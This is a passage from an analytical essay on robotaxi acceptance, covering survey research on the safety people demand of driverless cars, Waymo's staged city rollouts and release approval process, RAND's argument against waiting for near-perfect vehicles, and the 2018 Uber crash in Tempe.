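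In Study 1, only 11% of people would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. This is a problem for RAND's model-based case for introducing slightly safer cars early, because such cars can't save many lives if hardly anyone uses them.

People who rated their own driving highly wanted safer machines. In *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, Bonnefon explains that those who thought they were 70% to 95% better than average wanted cars that would eliminate around 90% of accidents. This is surprising because the questions were about taxis, and Premise 2 says that passengers should compare a robotaxi with a hired driver rather than with their own driving.

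Most people can be somewhat better drivers than average, because a few dangerous drivers raise the average accident rate. But in the earlier example with drunk drivers, the sober drivers had only about 15% fewer crashes than average, far too small a difference to explain the 66% in Study 1. Study 2 avoids this problem by using percentiles, since only half of all drivers can be in the safer half. According to Bonnefon, more than 80% of people put themselves in that half, and 5% rated themselves the best driver in the United States.

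In Study 2, people were more lenient toward human drivers than toward machines mainly when they thought the driver was at least as good as they were. In the regression, among people who rated their own driving at or below the 90th percentile, the odds of accepting a human driver at that level were more than five times the odds of accepting a machine. Among those who rated themselves higher, the ratio was only about 1.4.

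The pattern reversed at the bottom of the scale, where 19 people in Study 2 would ride in a self-driving car even if it were among the worst drivers in the country, but only one would ride with a human driver that bad. Shariff and colleagues suspect the 19 were enthusiasts who would ride in a self-driving car regardless of its safety record.

Study 3 tested whether correcting people's view of their own driving would lower how much safety they demand. Half of the participants first read a short explanation of the better-than-average effect, with driving as one of its examples. The explanation lowered their average rating of their own driving from the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and they also accepted less safe human drivers. But they wanted nearly the same level of safety from a machine as people who hadn't read the explanation, and the small difference could easily have been chance.

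The researchers had expected both requirements to fall. The result suggests that overconfidence isn't the main reason people demand so much of machines, even though the two were correlated in the first two studies. The gap between the 68th and 79th percentiles also somewhat overstates ordinary leniency toward human drivers, because the averages include people who had read the explanation and lowered their requirement only for humans.

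### How much of premise 3 survives

People extend only some of their leniency toward hired human drivers to machines. Premise 3 is therefore true of human drivers but supports the case for robotaxis less than it seems to. A robotaxi company has to offer a safer ride than an Uber driver does, and how much safer depends on the passenger.

If hired drivers are about as safe as other drivers, roughly two thirds of them fall below the 68th percentile required of human drivers, yet people ride with them every day. This is good evidence that people tolerate human drivers mostly because they aren't thinking about safety, and that some of this tolerance disappears when a researcher brings up safety.

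Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes would fall between the 75% and 90% levels in Study 1, if people treated injuries and accidents alike. That should satisfy many passengers, although the strictest would still refuse.

All of these answers are hypothetical. Shariff and colleagues collected Study 3's data in May 2018, soon after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and almost none of the participants could have taken a driverless taxi. Study 3's participants were paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website, so they are less representative of the country than those in the other two studies. The experiments measured whether people would knowingly accept a risk, not whether they would come back after a bad ride.

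The experiments also did not cleanly compare a robotaxi with a personal automated car, which is the comparison the wider argument needs. Study 2 unintentionally comes close. Its question about self-driving cars was how safe one would have to be before people would "buy" it, but the answer scale was about riding in one, so it is unclear whether participants were thinking of buying or riding.

Polls offer only rough evidence. Gallup found in October 2025 that 19% of Americans would own or lease a driverless car. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 36% had ridden in one or would want to. That fits the idea that rides are easier to accept than ownership, but a car costs thousands of times as much as a ride, and the two polls asked different questions. Researchers could easily test the idea properly by describing the same ADS, with the same safety record, to two random groups, telling one that it drives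 a taxi and the other that it comes in a car they could own.

### Four to five times as safe

Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu had reached a similar result in China. Security Magazine's *Survey Says Self Driving Cars Should Reduce Traffic Fatalities* (2018) describes their survey of 499 residents of Tianjin. Half judged risks from human-driven cars and half judged risks from self-driving cars. Each risk was given as a frequency, such as one death per so many kilometers, and people rated it as one they would never accept, find hard to accept, find easy to accept or fully accept.

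The researchers compared the two groups and concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths. Waymo has passed that level for injuries on city streets but has not driven far enough to show the same for deaths.

The global risk of dying in traffic, 17.4 deaths per 100,000 people, was 350 times the level that half of the survey's respondents would accept from self-driving cars. If they accepted four to five times as much risk from human drivers, ordinary traffic was still roughly 70 to 90 times too dangerous by their stated standard. They lived in a large city with ordinary traffic, so they can't have been applying anything like that standard when they crossed the street.

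In practice, people therefore probably demand less of both humans and machines than their answers to questions about abstract risks suggest. The difference between the two groups is more believable than either group's absolute standard.

### Betrayal by a safety device

People may also judge a robotaxi crash harshly because companies sell robotaxis as a safer way to travel. Betrayal aversion is the tendency to react especially badly when something meant to protect people harms them. Shariff and colleagues cite a 2003 paper by Koehler and Gershoff in which people awarded fire victims higher punitive damages when a smoke alarm had caused the fire than when a refrigerator had.

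In the same paper, people were willing to accept more danger to avoid a betrayal. Participants chose between two vaccines. Out of every 10,000 people, one vaccine would fail to protect 200. The other would fail to protect only 100 but would itself harm one person. Participants preferred the first, even though it left almost twice as many people worse off.

If people think of robotaxis in this way, they might prefer an ordinary Uber to a robotaxi that prevents most crashes but occasionally causes one that no human would have caused. However, the participants in those experiments weren't judging robotaxis, and passengers rely on taxi drivers for protection too. The effect probably depends on what the company has promised. Nidhi Kalra, who studies driverless cars at RAND, told NPR that the companies set the public's high expectations. Waymo has advertised that its technology will "keep you safe".

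Shariff and colleagues suggest talking more about convenience, which may suit passengers well. When YouGov asked in May 2026 about the advantages of driverless taxis, 45% of people chose not having to tip, 40% chose availability at all hours and only 17% chose fewer accidents. Reimer, of MIT's AgeLab, told Sataua that companies should be more open about their cars' limits, because people accept technology more readily when they understand what it can't do. Both suggestions seem right, though a company can hardly avoid discussing safety when it applies for a permit.

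### What people tell pollsters

National polls from 2025 and 2026 consistently show public wariness of robotaxis and other self-driving vehicles. Puma, in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, reports that 13% of US drivers in the American Automobile Association's (AAA) 2025 survey would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it, while about 60% were afraid to. Kelley Blue Book adds that 53% would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. In Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025), 56% were unlikely to try one. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in which 71% would be uncomfortable riding in one. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* reports that Britons were warier than Americans and everyone else surveyed, with 73% uneasy.

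Attitudes have hardly changed as the technology has spread. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) combines comfort with self-driving vehicles and interest in buying one into a score out of 100. The score was 37 in 2023, 39 in 2024 and 39 in April 2026.

AAA's earlier surveys suggest that fear can fade slowly after a shock. Shariff and colleagues report that the share of Americans afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% to 73% between late 2017 and April 2018, around the time of fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla. By 2025 it had fallen back to about 60%.

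Some people probably refuse robotaxis for reasons other than crash risk. CoMotion's *Robotaxis' public opinion problem* covers a poll in which 42% of respondents said they would still refuse a robotaxi if they could assume it was completely safe. A better crash record would not change their minds. They may worry about drivers' jobs or dislike being alone with a machine.

Limits on how driverless cars are used seem to reassure many of the others. In JD Power's survey, 54% had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, but only 31% would trust it to carry children. Neiss reports that people in an April 2026 survey were most comfortable with driverless cars where speed limits were low and least comfortable in snow or ice. The conditions people prefer are close to the ones robotaxi companies chose for engineering reasons. This gives robotaxis an advantage over general self-driving,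 which would also have to win people's trust in snow and on freeways.

### What people do

Uber's riders accepted autonomous rides more often than polls would suggest. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in October 2024 that half of riders declined autonomous rides where the company offered them, according to Electrek's *Half of Uber's riders say no to self-driving cars*. Electrek took this as a sign of distrust, but an acceptance rate of about half is surprisingly high given that only 9% of respondents in YouGov's August 2025 poll preferred a driverless taxi at equal cost and convenience.

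The two figures aren't strictly comparable. Uber's customers already used an app to ride in strangers' cars, and they lived in the few places where driverless rides were available. Some may have accepted or declined a driverless car because of how far away it was. Even so, people seem to decide differently when a car is on its way than when they are answering a poll. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found a similar split, with Americans' impression of Waymo getting worse while more of them would consider using it.

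Waymo has grown to more than half a million rides a week, so enough people are willing to ride to fill a few thousand cars. Much of that growth comes from adding cars and cities, so it doesn't show that most people have changed their minds. In Los Angeles County, 5% of residents had used an automated ride-hailing service in the past year, compared with 28% who had used Uber or Lyft. A company can run a large taxi service for a small minority, which is one reason robotaxis are an easier goal than replacing everybody's car.

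Many Waymo passengers have also paid extra. This Life Mag's *Waymo Closes in on Uber and Lyft Prices* (2026) cites data from the company Obi showing that Waymo rides cost 30% to 40% more than conventional ride-hailing in June 2025. By late 2025, Obi's data on nearly 100,000 rides in San Francisco showed that Waymo cost 12.7% more than Uber and 27.3% more than Lyft.

Waymo's premium shows that some people prefer a robotaxi, but it is smaller than it looks because some passengers tip Uber drivers. If an Uber costs $20, a Waymo at the later premium would cost $22.54, which is less than the $23 paid by a passenger who tips the Uber driver 15%. The fall in the premium is also hard to interpret, because Waymo may have needed lower prices to attract less enthusiastic passengers or may have had more cars to fill.

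In China, by contrast, low prices helped attract passengers. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi*, interviewed 18 people who had used robotaxis there, mostly Baidu's. Besides low prices, friends' recommendations and curiosity had drawn them in. They disagreed sharply about safety. Some were anxious about having so little control, while others thought robotaxis safer than human drivers because the cars obeyed traffic laws and had no driver to argue with. Cheap rides can evidently attract people before they are sure the cars are safe.

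### Does riding build trust?

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with them. In the Pew survey, 40% of these riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024) found that 76% of robotaxi riders were confident in self-driving vehicles, compared with 20% of the general public. If riding causes the difference, a company could make a city's residents more tolerant of robotaxis by giving them rides, and premise 3 would matter less.

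But people choose whether to ride, and those who already like the idea are more likely to try it. Out of every 100 adults in Bishop's figures, about two had ridden and were very comfortable, three had ridden and were less comfortable, and five had never ridden but were very comfortable. So about 30% of the very comfortable people had ridden, compared with 3% of the rest. Riding may have made some people more comfortable, or people who were already very comfortable may have been about nine times as likely to ride.

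A ninefold difference can also exist between ordinary demographic groups. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden in an automated vehicle, compared with 1.1% of those 65 and older. People with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have ridden in one as people with some college education. Younger and highly educated people were also more comfortable with the cars in general.

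People who live near robotaxis but haven't used them are a useful comparison group, because few of them moved there for the robotaxis. In JD Power's 2024 interviews, 34% of them were confident, compared with 20% of the general public and 76% of riders. Their higher confidence than the general public's suggests that familiarity helps, while the larger gap between them and riders must reflect both the effect of riding and who chooses to ride.

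Comparisons between places suggest the same. FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey by a group campaigning for stricter safety rules. In Austin, where Waymo had operated longer, 36% considered automated vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. InsideEVs describes another survey in which 69% of women outside Waymo's service areas worried more about driverless technology than about harassment or assault by human drivers, compared with 56% of women within those areas. But Austin residents were probably more open to new technology before Waymo arrived, and Waymo chose its cities partly for their likely customers.

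Some passengers would rather not have a human driver. In the Los Angeles survey, 21% of women felt safe from harassment or crime in a robotaxi, compared with 13% in an Uber or Lyft, while men saw almost no difference. Premise 3 compares only driving errors, but a hired driver can harm a passenger in other ways, so the premise understates the case for robotaxis.

A company could measure how much riding in robotaxis changes people's minds by offering free rides to a random half of the people in a neighborhood and later surveying both halves, including those who turned the offer down. Without such an experiment, it is reasonable to think that riding builds some trust, but not that the 95% of Americans who haven't ridden would react as the first 5% did.

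### People outside the car

Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers share the risk of a robotaxi ride but, unlike passengers, can't refuse it, so passengers' willingness to ride can't count as consent for them. YouGov's May 2026 poll asked how safe people would feel in three roles.

| Role | Would feel safe with driverless cars | Would feel safe without them |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 29% | 81% |
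| Driver in a city | 31% | 69% |
| Pedestrian in a city | 27% | 65% |

61% of respondents thought a car driven by an average person was safer to encounter at a crosswalk, and 11% thought a driverless car was. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers have, which suggests that most of those who favored the human driver are mistaken. But people can reasonably object to a risk that a company imposes on them, even if they overestimate it.

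Passengers and pedestrians can also want different things from the software. In Bonnefon's example, a car that leaves less room when overtaking a cyclist puts the cyclist in slightly more danger and its own passengers in slightly less. One driver could do this for a lifetime without hurting anyone, but a whole fleet doing it would change the number of cyclists injured each year. Deng and He cite research by Jia and colleagues in which users preferred robotaxis that put passengers' safety first. A company that listened only to its customers might therefore program its cars in a way that cyclists would never agree to.

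Governments have dealt with a similar transfer of risk before. Bull bars are metal tubes on the front of a car that protect it in a collision with a large animal. A 1996 British study estimated that they caused two or three extra pedestrian deaths a year, and the European Union eventually banned them. Software would be harder to regulate, as Bonnefon admits, because the risk comes from many small decisions instead of one visible part.

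Some objections have nothing to do with crashes. Streetsblog SF (2026) argues that driverless cars are still cars and bring the usual problems of cars to city streets. Someone who never takes a taxi may get more traffic outside their home without any benefit.

Defenders of robotaxis can reply that nobody consented to human drivers either. Pedestrians have no say when a careless driver renews a license, and a rule that required everyone's consent would ban all cars. If a robotaxi is less likely to hit people than the Uber it replaces, pedestrians are safer and have no less say than before.

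This is a good answer to anyone who demands individual consent, but it doesn't show that passengers can consent for everyone else. Human driving has a kind of collective permission, because elected governments decide who gets a license and how fast people may drive, and voters can change those rules. Robotaxis need the same kind of permission. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, about three quarters of respondents thought communities should have a say in how transportation uses AI. In YouGov's poll, 51% opposed allowing driverless taxis in their own town and 31% supported it. Premise 3 can help explain why people buy rides, but a city would need other reasons to allow robotaxis.

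Opposition may soften where people see robotaxis every day. In a San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, reported by Mass Transit, 42% called self-driving cars "a good thing", 18% viewed them negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. San Francisco is an unusual city, but voters are a better group than passengers to ask whether robotaxis should be allowed, because they include people who encounter Waymos only on the street.

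## How a staged rollout works

No company can prove that its robotaxis are safer than human drivers before deploying them among the public. In RAND's *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that automated cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Test fleets at the time would have needed decades or even centuries to drive that far.

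A company therefore has to launch on incomplete evidence. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) addresses this problem. Many people think the cars should be at least as safe as human-driven ones, but the company has to decide whether they will be before it has the driving record to show it.

Robotaxi operators start with few cars and few riders, and add more as their record grows. Premise 5 depends on this working. Each stage has to produce evidence useful for the next, and a mistake at an early stage should hurt few people.

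### The stages in a new city

eWeek's *Waymo Coming to Detroit, San Diego, and Las Vegas* gives Waymo's usual order. Human drivers map the city, the cars start driving without anyone at the wheel, a limited group gets access, and then the service opens to everyone. Before the human driver leaves, Waymo also tests the ADS with an employee behind the wheel. It doesn't publish the scores that open each stage, but its papers and state filings describe the kinds of evidence it uses.

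During mapping, engineers study local traffic laws and driving habits and update the software to match. The rollout in that city can move to the next stage once the cars have a usable map and can follow the local rules. Streets or weather that the ADS can't yet handle stay outside the ODD.

The ADS then drives while a trained employee watches and takes over when necessary. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) explains that the company compares the driving in each new city with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities, and refines the software if needed. Lessons from one city can help in others. Testing in Miami's rain, for example, helped Waymo offer driverless rides in wet weather in California and Phoenix.

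When an employee takes over from the car, Waymo can't observe what the car would have done alone. Waymo raises the same objection to Tesla's supervised miles. It therefore simulates the rest of the encounter as if the employee had not intervened, including how other drivers and pedestrians would have reacted. If the simulated car hits somebody, Waymo counts the crash toward a predicted crash rate. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) acknowledges "a fair degree of uncertainty" about how people would have behaved. If the predictions miss their targets, Waymo delays the next step and works on the problems.

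Employees are the first passengers to ride with nobody at the wheel. They report on the service, and the company finds out whether the cars do as well as it predicted. A serious crash or an unexpected hazard can lead it to restrict the cars or put human drivers back in them. Carrying only employees doesn't protect pedestrians, though. Denver reached this stage in July 2026, but The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that Waymo wouldn't say how many employees it had there, so outsiders couldn't tell how big the trial was.

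The company next invites members of the public to ride. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa by the time Waymo began gradually admitting them in September. These riders go to places and travel at hours that employees might not, and they misuse the cars in ways that employees wouldn't. The company can send fewer invitations if its cars or support staff struggle.

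Once anyone can hail a ride, the company no longer chooses its passengers, but it still controls the cars. Waymo says in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed with California's Public Utilities Commission, that it may restrict some or all of its cars at certain times of day, near certain road features or in certain weather.

The same filing shows that Waymo chose much of the staging itself. By May 2025, its California approvals covered freeways, rural roads and every speed limit, but it didn't take ordinary riders onto freeways there until November. The legal minimum is also low, since California now requires only 100,000 test miles before a company can offer driverless commercial service, according to the law firm Covington (2026). At the human injury rate Waymo uses for comparison, a fleet only as safe as an average driver would have about a two-in-three chance of covering that distance without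 an injury crash.

### Why small steps limit harm

Suppose a new software release has a flaw that causes one serious crash per million miles. One fleet drives 100,000 miles a week, which takes about 100 cars. Another drives 4 million, roughly what Waymo's whole fleet drove each week in the spring of 2026.

| | 100,000 miles a week | 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| Expected serious crashes per week | 0.1 | 4 |
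| Average wait for the first one | 10 weeks | Under 2 days |
| Expected crashes if engineers find and fix the flaw after four weeks | 0.4 | 16 |
| Expected crashes if the first crash reveals the flaw and the fix takes two more weeks | 1.2 | 9 |

If engineers find the flaw after four weeks, perhaps by studying recordings, the small fleet does a fortieth of the harm because it has driven a fortieth of the miles.

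The small fleet's advantage shrinks if it takes a crash to reveal the flaw. Both fleets then need about a million miles to find it, with one serious crash expected by then, though the large fleet gets there sooner. The remaining difference comes from the two weeks when the company keeps its cars running while it works on the fix. A large fleet that stopped immediately would do no more harm than the small one, so a company's willingness to suspend service matters as much as the size of its steps.

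Small trials also miss flaws. Over four weeks, the small fleet has only a one-in-three chance of having a serious crash, so in two trials out of three the company would see nothing wrong and pass the flaw on to the large fleet. The small fleet would have to drive for 30 weeks to have a 95% chance of at least one serious crash.

This is why near misses are valuable. If the flaw caused 50 near misses for every serious crash, the small fleet could expect 20 near misses in four weeks. An operator that studies them can learn about the flaw before anyone gets hurt. If it waits for crashes instead, it may learn little from a short trial and still feel reassured.

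A company with 4,000 cars can still roll out an update in small steps by sending it to 100 of them first. In 2020, Waymo cited its direct control of its fleet as a reason its launch decisions differ from those for cars sold to the public.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo's safety framework consists of its safety principles, tests and decision-making procedures. Its safety case is the argument that this framework is good enough to ensure an "absence of unreasonable risk", the standard the company has to meet. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), the argument covers the whole taxi service, including the hardware, the driving, remote assistance and roadside help.

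*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that the company reviews before each release. Six of them deal most directly with how the cars behave on the road.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Whether the ADS avoids crashes that other people start, usually compared with a model of an alert, sober driver |
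| Predicted crash risk | A forecast from real and simulated crashes and near misses, compared with human drivers at each level of severity |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops badly, slows traffic or gets stranded, especially near fast roads |
| Traffic law | Whether the ADS follows the rules in tests and on the road |
| High-severity situations | How it handles the situations most likely to injure someone, and how often engineers still discover new ones |
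| Field safety | Problems that appear in service, and whether they call for a suspension |

The other six cover hazards in the design, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, interactions with pedestrians and cyclists, software bugs, and the tracking of known risks.

In the collision avoidance tests, engineers sort the scenarios into groups. The ADS's score rises when it does better than the model driver and falls when it does worse. Each group has its own pass mark, so a good score in scenarios with other cars shouldn't hide a bad one in scenarios with cyclists. This partly answers the complaint that an average can conceal a blunder.

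The expert in charge of each method reports on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders then drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board makes the decision. In Waymo's 2020 account, the board was made up of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams. The board approves the targets before the evaluation starts, which makes them harder to lower after seeing the results.

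The board can also approve a release with limits. It can cap the miles the fleet may drive, divide those miles between cities, exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, and give the software to a few cars first. Between reviews, on-call engineers can take all or part of the fleet off the road at any hour.

Failing one criterion doesn't automatically stop a release, though Favarò and colleagues write that a single event has blocked an entire deployment and led Waymo to restrict another already running. This leaves a lot to judgment. A board weighing twelve kinds of evidence can notice things a checklist would miss, but it can also rationalize a launch, and its members all work for a company with growth targets.

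After the launch, Waymo compares the cars' performance on the road with its predictions. If the cars do worse than predicted, it can restrict them and correct its methods. Favarò and colleagues expected in 2023 that crash data would take several years to give high confidence, so until then each decision rests mainly on simulation and testing.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can repeat the crash comparison because Waymo publishes a list of the federal reports it counted and the outcome it assigned to each. Waymo calls this record a "retrospective validation" of its driving. People can also read the company's California filings, which include maps of the permitted area, and have 20 days to protest them formally.

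Outsiders can't see the targets, the test scenarios, the mileage caps or the reports that the Safety Board reads. Favarò and colleagues describe their 2023 account as a methods paper rather than a results paper, and it isn't the safety case itself. Different people wrote the safety case and ran the tests, and a third reviewer checked for bias, but all of them worked inside the company.

The missing forecasts matter because a company can have a good safety record and still predict it badly. Suppose Waymo predicted 0.3 injury crashes per million miles and then had 0.67. The public would see an 82% reduction compared with human drivers, but Waymo's engineers would know that injury crashes were more than twice as common as they had expected, which would be a good reason to distrust their next forecast. If the company published its predictions before each launch, outsiders could judge its forecasting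 method as well as its safety record.

Waymo (2023) argues that safety cases can give regulators "an unprecedented line of sight" into a company's reasoning, but that is true only if regulators can read them and question the evidence. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists a structured safety case among the new permit requirements, so the state may learn more than the public.

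### From Phoenix to the freeways

In its first rollout, Waymo began carrying invited riders in the Phoenix area in 2017 and introduced driverless public rides in 2020, according to Waymo (2022). In San Francisco, it removed the human driver in March 2022, and California approved its driverless commercial service in August 2023.

Waymo expanded to Los Angeles next. By January 2025, it had about 100 cars there across 79 square miles, and it had kept them off freeways until that month (Los Angeles Times, 2025). It launched in Austin and Atlanta later that year in partnership with Uber.

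By Waymo's own count, its driverless mileage started very small in each city and then grew quickly.

| City | First year in the count | Driverless miles that year | Driverless miles in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | 74,000 | 20.9 million |
| San Francisco | 2022 | 70,000 | 13.5 million |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | 140,000 | 5.0 million |

Each of those first years involved about as much driving as the small fleet in the example does in a week. Starting with so little driving was very cautious, but it could reveal only common problems. The growth afterward was much less gradual, with a 36-fold increase in Los Angeles in a single year.

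Freeway driving had its own staged rollout. In January 2024, Waymo (2024) announced that employees would be able to take driverless freeway trips across Phoenix. The company had a commercial reason to use freeways, which could make a trip from the airport to northern Scottsdale 50% faster. It later extended freeway driving with employees and guests to San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) reports that the cars had driven millions of freeway miles by the time public riders could take freeway trips.

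Those rides began on November 12, 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Customers who had opted in to new features went first, and others would follow gradually, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on Freeways in First for US* (2025). The first public rides came 22 months after Waymo announced employee trips.

### The case against waiting

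If robotaxis are safer than the drivers they replace, a cautious rollout can also lead to deaths and injuries in crashes that a faster one would have prevented.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two futures for the United States. In one, people can buy automated cars as soon as the cars are slightly safer than an average driver. In the other, regulators require the cars to be nearly perfect first.

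| | Introduce early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| First cars on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than an average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Automated cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modeled 500 futures with different assumptions. In every one, introducing self-driving cars early saved more lives in the long run. The early cars drive only slightly better than people at first, but they spread sooner and improve as they drive.

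The model's results depend on its inputs. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that users must supply estimates of how quickly people will adopt automated cars and how quickly the cars will improve, because the model doesn't predict either. Users also enter assumptions about how much people will drive, how much safer ordinary cars will become, and whether companies can upgrade automated cars already on the road.

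RAND's argument for early sales relies partly on the assumption that cars need widespread use to become much safer, which now looks doubtful. Waymo reached its 82% reduction in injury crashes with a few thousand taxis and extensive simulation, without first selling millions of cars that were barely better than human drivers. This suggests that a company can learn much of what it needs from a small fleet and then expand, which does less harm than keeping the cars off the road until 2040.

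The model's comparison also leaves out the possibility that an early disaster turns the public or the government against the technology. Kalra herself warned that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could "grind the industry to a halt". She thought the right policy was probably somewhere between launching cars that are just better than average and waiting for nearly perfect ones.

Suppose the backlash from a disaster ended adoption completely, so that the early cars saved nobody, while the cautious path carried no such risk. By RAND's totals, early introduction would still save more lives on average unless the disaster had at least a 47% chance of happening. If the disaster only pushed adoption back to the 2040 schedule, the early path would save roughly as many lives as waiting. Backlash is therefore a reason to wait only if it is both likely and very long-lasting. RAND discloses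 that Kalra's husband had co-founded a robotics company, Nuro, and had worked on Google's driverless cars, but anyone can check this arithmetic.

RAND argues mainly against setting a very high safety standard. Its argument is weaker against taking small steps, because a staged rollout also starts before the cars are perfect, but it does count against staying small once the evidence is good. At Waymo's reported rates, each million miles that its cars take over from average drivers prevents about three injury crashes. If Waymo waits ten weeks before adding a million miles a week, about 31 injury crashes happen that its cars would have prevented. For a car only 10% safer than average, the same delay would lead to about four.

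Those figures favor the robotaxis by assuming that they replace average drivers and add no traffic, but the difference between the figures is still useful. A company whose car is barely safer loses little by waiting for more evidence, and it is also the company most likely to find that its car isn't safer at all. The case for expanding quickly gets stronger as the car's safety record improves.

### Was the expansion in 2026 still conservative?

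Waymo kept the stages in 2026 but went through some of them much faster. It began driverless trips in Miami in November 2025 and opened Miami and Orlando to everyone on April 15, 2026. Dallas followed on August 4 (Waymo, 2026), and San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa opened on October 14. The time from the first driverless trips to opening to everyone was about five months in Miami, about ten in San Antonio, and about three in San Diego and Tampa.

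The differences between cities are mildly reassuring because they suggest that Waymo wasn't simply following a fixed schedule. Las Vegas was in the same July announcement as San Diego and Tampa, but not among the cities that opened in September. Permits or a shortage of cars could also explain these differences, so they don't prove that safety reviews delayed any launch.

Waymo also has a good argument for moving faster. The company says that local peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city", and its results in Atlanta and Austin support this for warm cities with similar streets. If most of what Waymo learned in Phoenix still applies in Tampa, repeating three years of work there would be a waste.

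A three-month rollout can't show much by itself. A hundred cars would drive about 1.4 million miles in that time. At the average human rate they would have about five injury crashes, and at Waymo's usual rate about one. Waymo would probably notice if its cars had become as dangerous as human drivers. But if something about the new city had only doubled their injury rate, the cars would have about two crashes instead of one, which could easily be chance. Waymo would have to rely on near misses and simulation to find the problem.

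The September launches also changed several things at once. They brought what Waymo (2026) called its "newest vehicle platform and next-generation driver" to new cities, and Denver added a colder climate. The vehicle, the Ojai, had carried its first public riders only on May 28. If a car behaves badly, engineers have to work out which change caused it, and experience with the older cars in Phoenix is less helpful.

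At the end of 2025, Waymo (2025) was preparing for service in over 20 more cities, including Tokyo and London, where its cars will have to drive on the left.

Waymo's expansion was reasonably conservative where it took familiar cars and software to another warm city, but less clearly so where it combined a new city with a new vehicle and new weather. Waymo spent nearly two years preparing for freeways, far longer than it spent on Tampa, and still had to take its cars off them in 2026. The length of a stage is therefore a poor measure of caution. Better measures are how much the new task differs from the old one and how quickly the company cuts back when its cars do something unexpected.

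## What happened after failures: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Premise 5 predicts that regulators and the public will be more patient with a company that has expanded carefully. That patience matters most after a car has done something dangerous. An Uber test car killed a woman in 2018, a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian in 2023, and Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026. Uber and Cruise eventually abandoned their self-driving programs, while Waymo lost only its freeway service. These outcomes roughly fit premise 5, but Waymo's caution may not explain why it fared better.

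### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The car had no passengers, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in a 2019 report. The ADS first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 360 feet away. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the ADS discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was moving into the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

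The ADS predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake hard. The company had also disabled Volvo's automatic braking whenever the ADS was driving. The employee was supposed to intervene when these systems didn't, but she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one.

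The NTSB named the employee's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, its weak supervision of its test drivers, and Arizona's lack of oversight. According to The Information, an Uber manager named Robbie Miller had warned executives in writing five days before the crash that "we shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles."

Uber stopped its tests in every city after the crash. Eight days later Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, who had welcomed Uber's cars to the state in 2016, suspended its testing there. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, with two employees in each car and a top speed of 25 mph, and only by day in good weather. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but the employee in the car, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. By then Uber had stopped developing the technology. In December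 2020 it had agreed to hand its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora, and to invest $400 million in Aurora.

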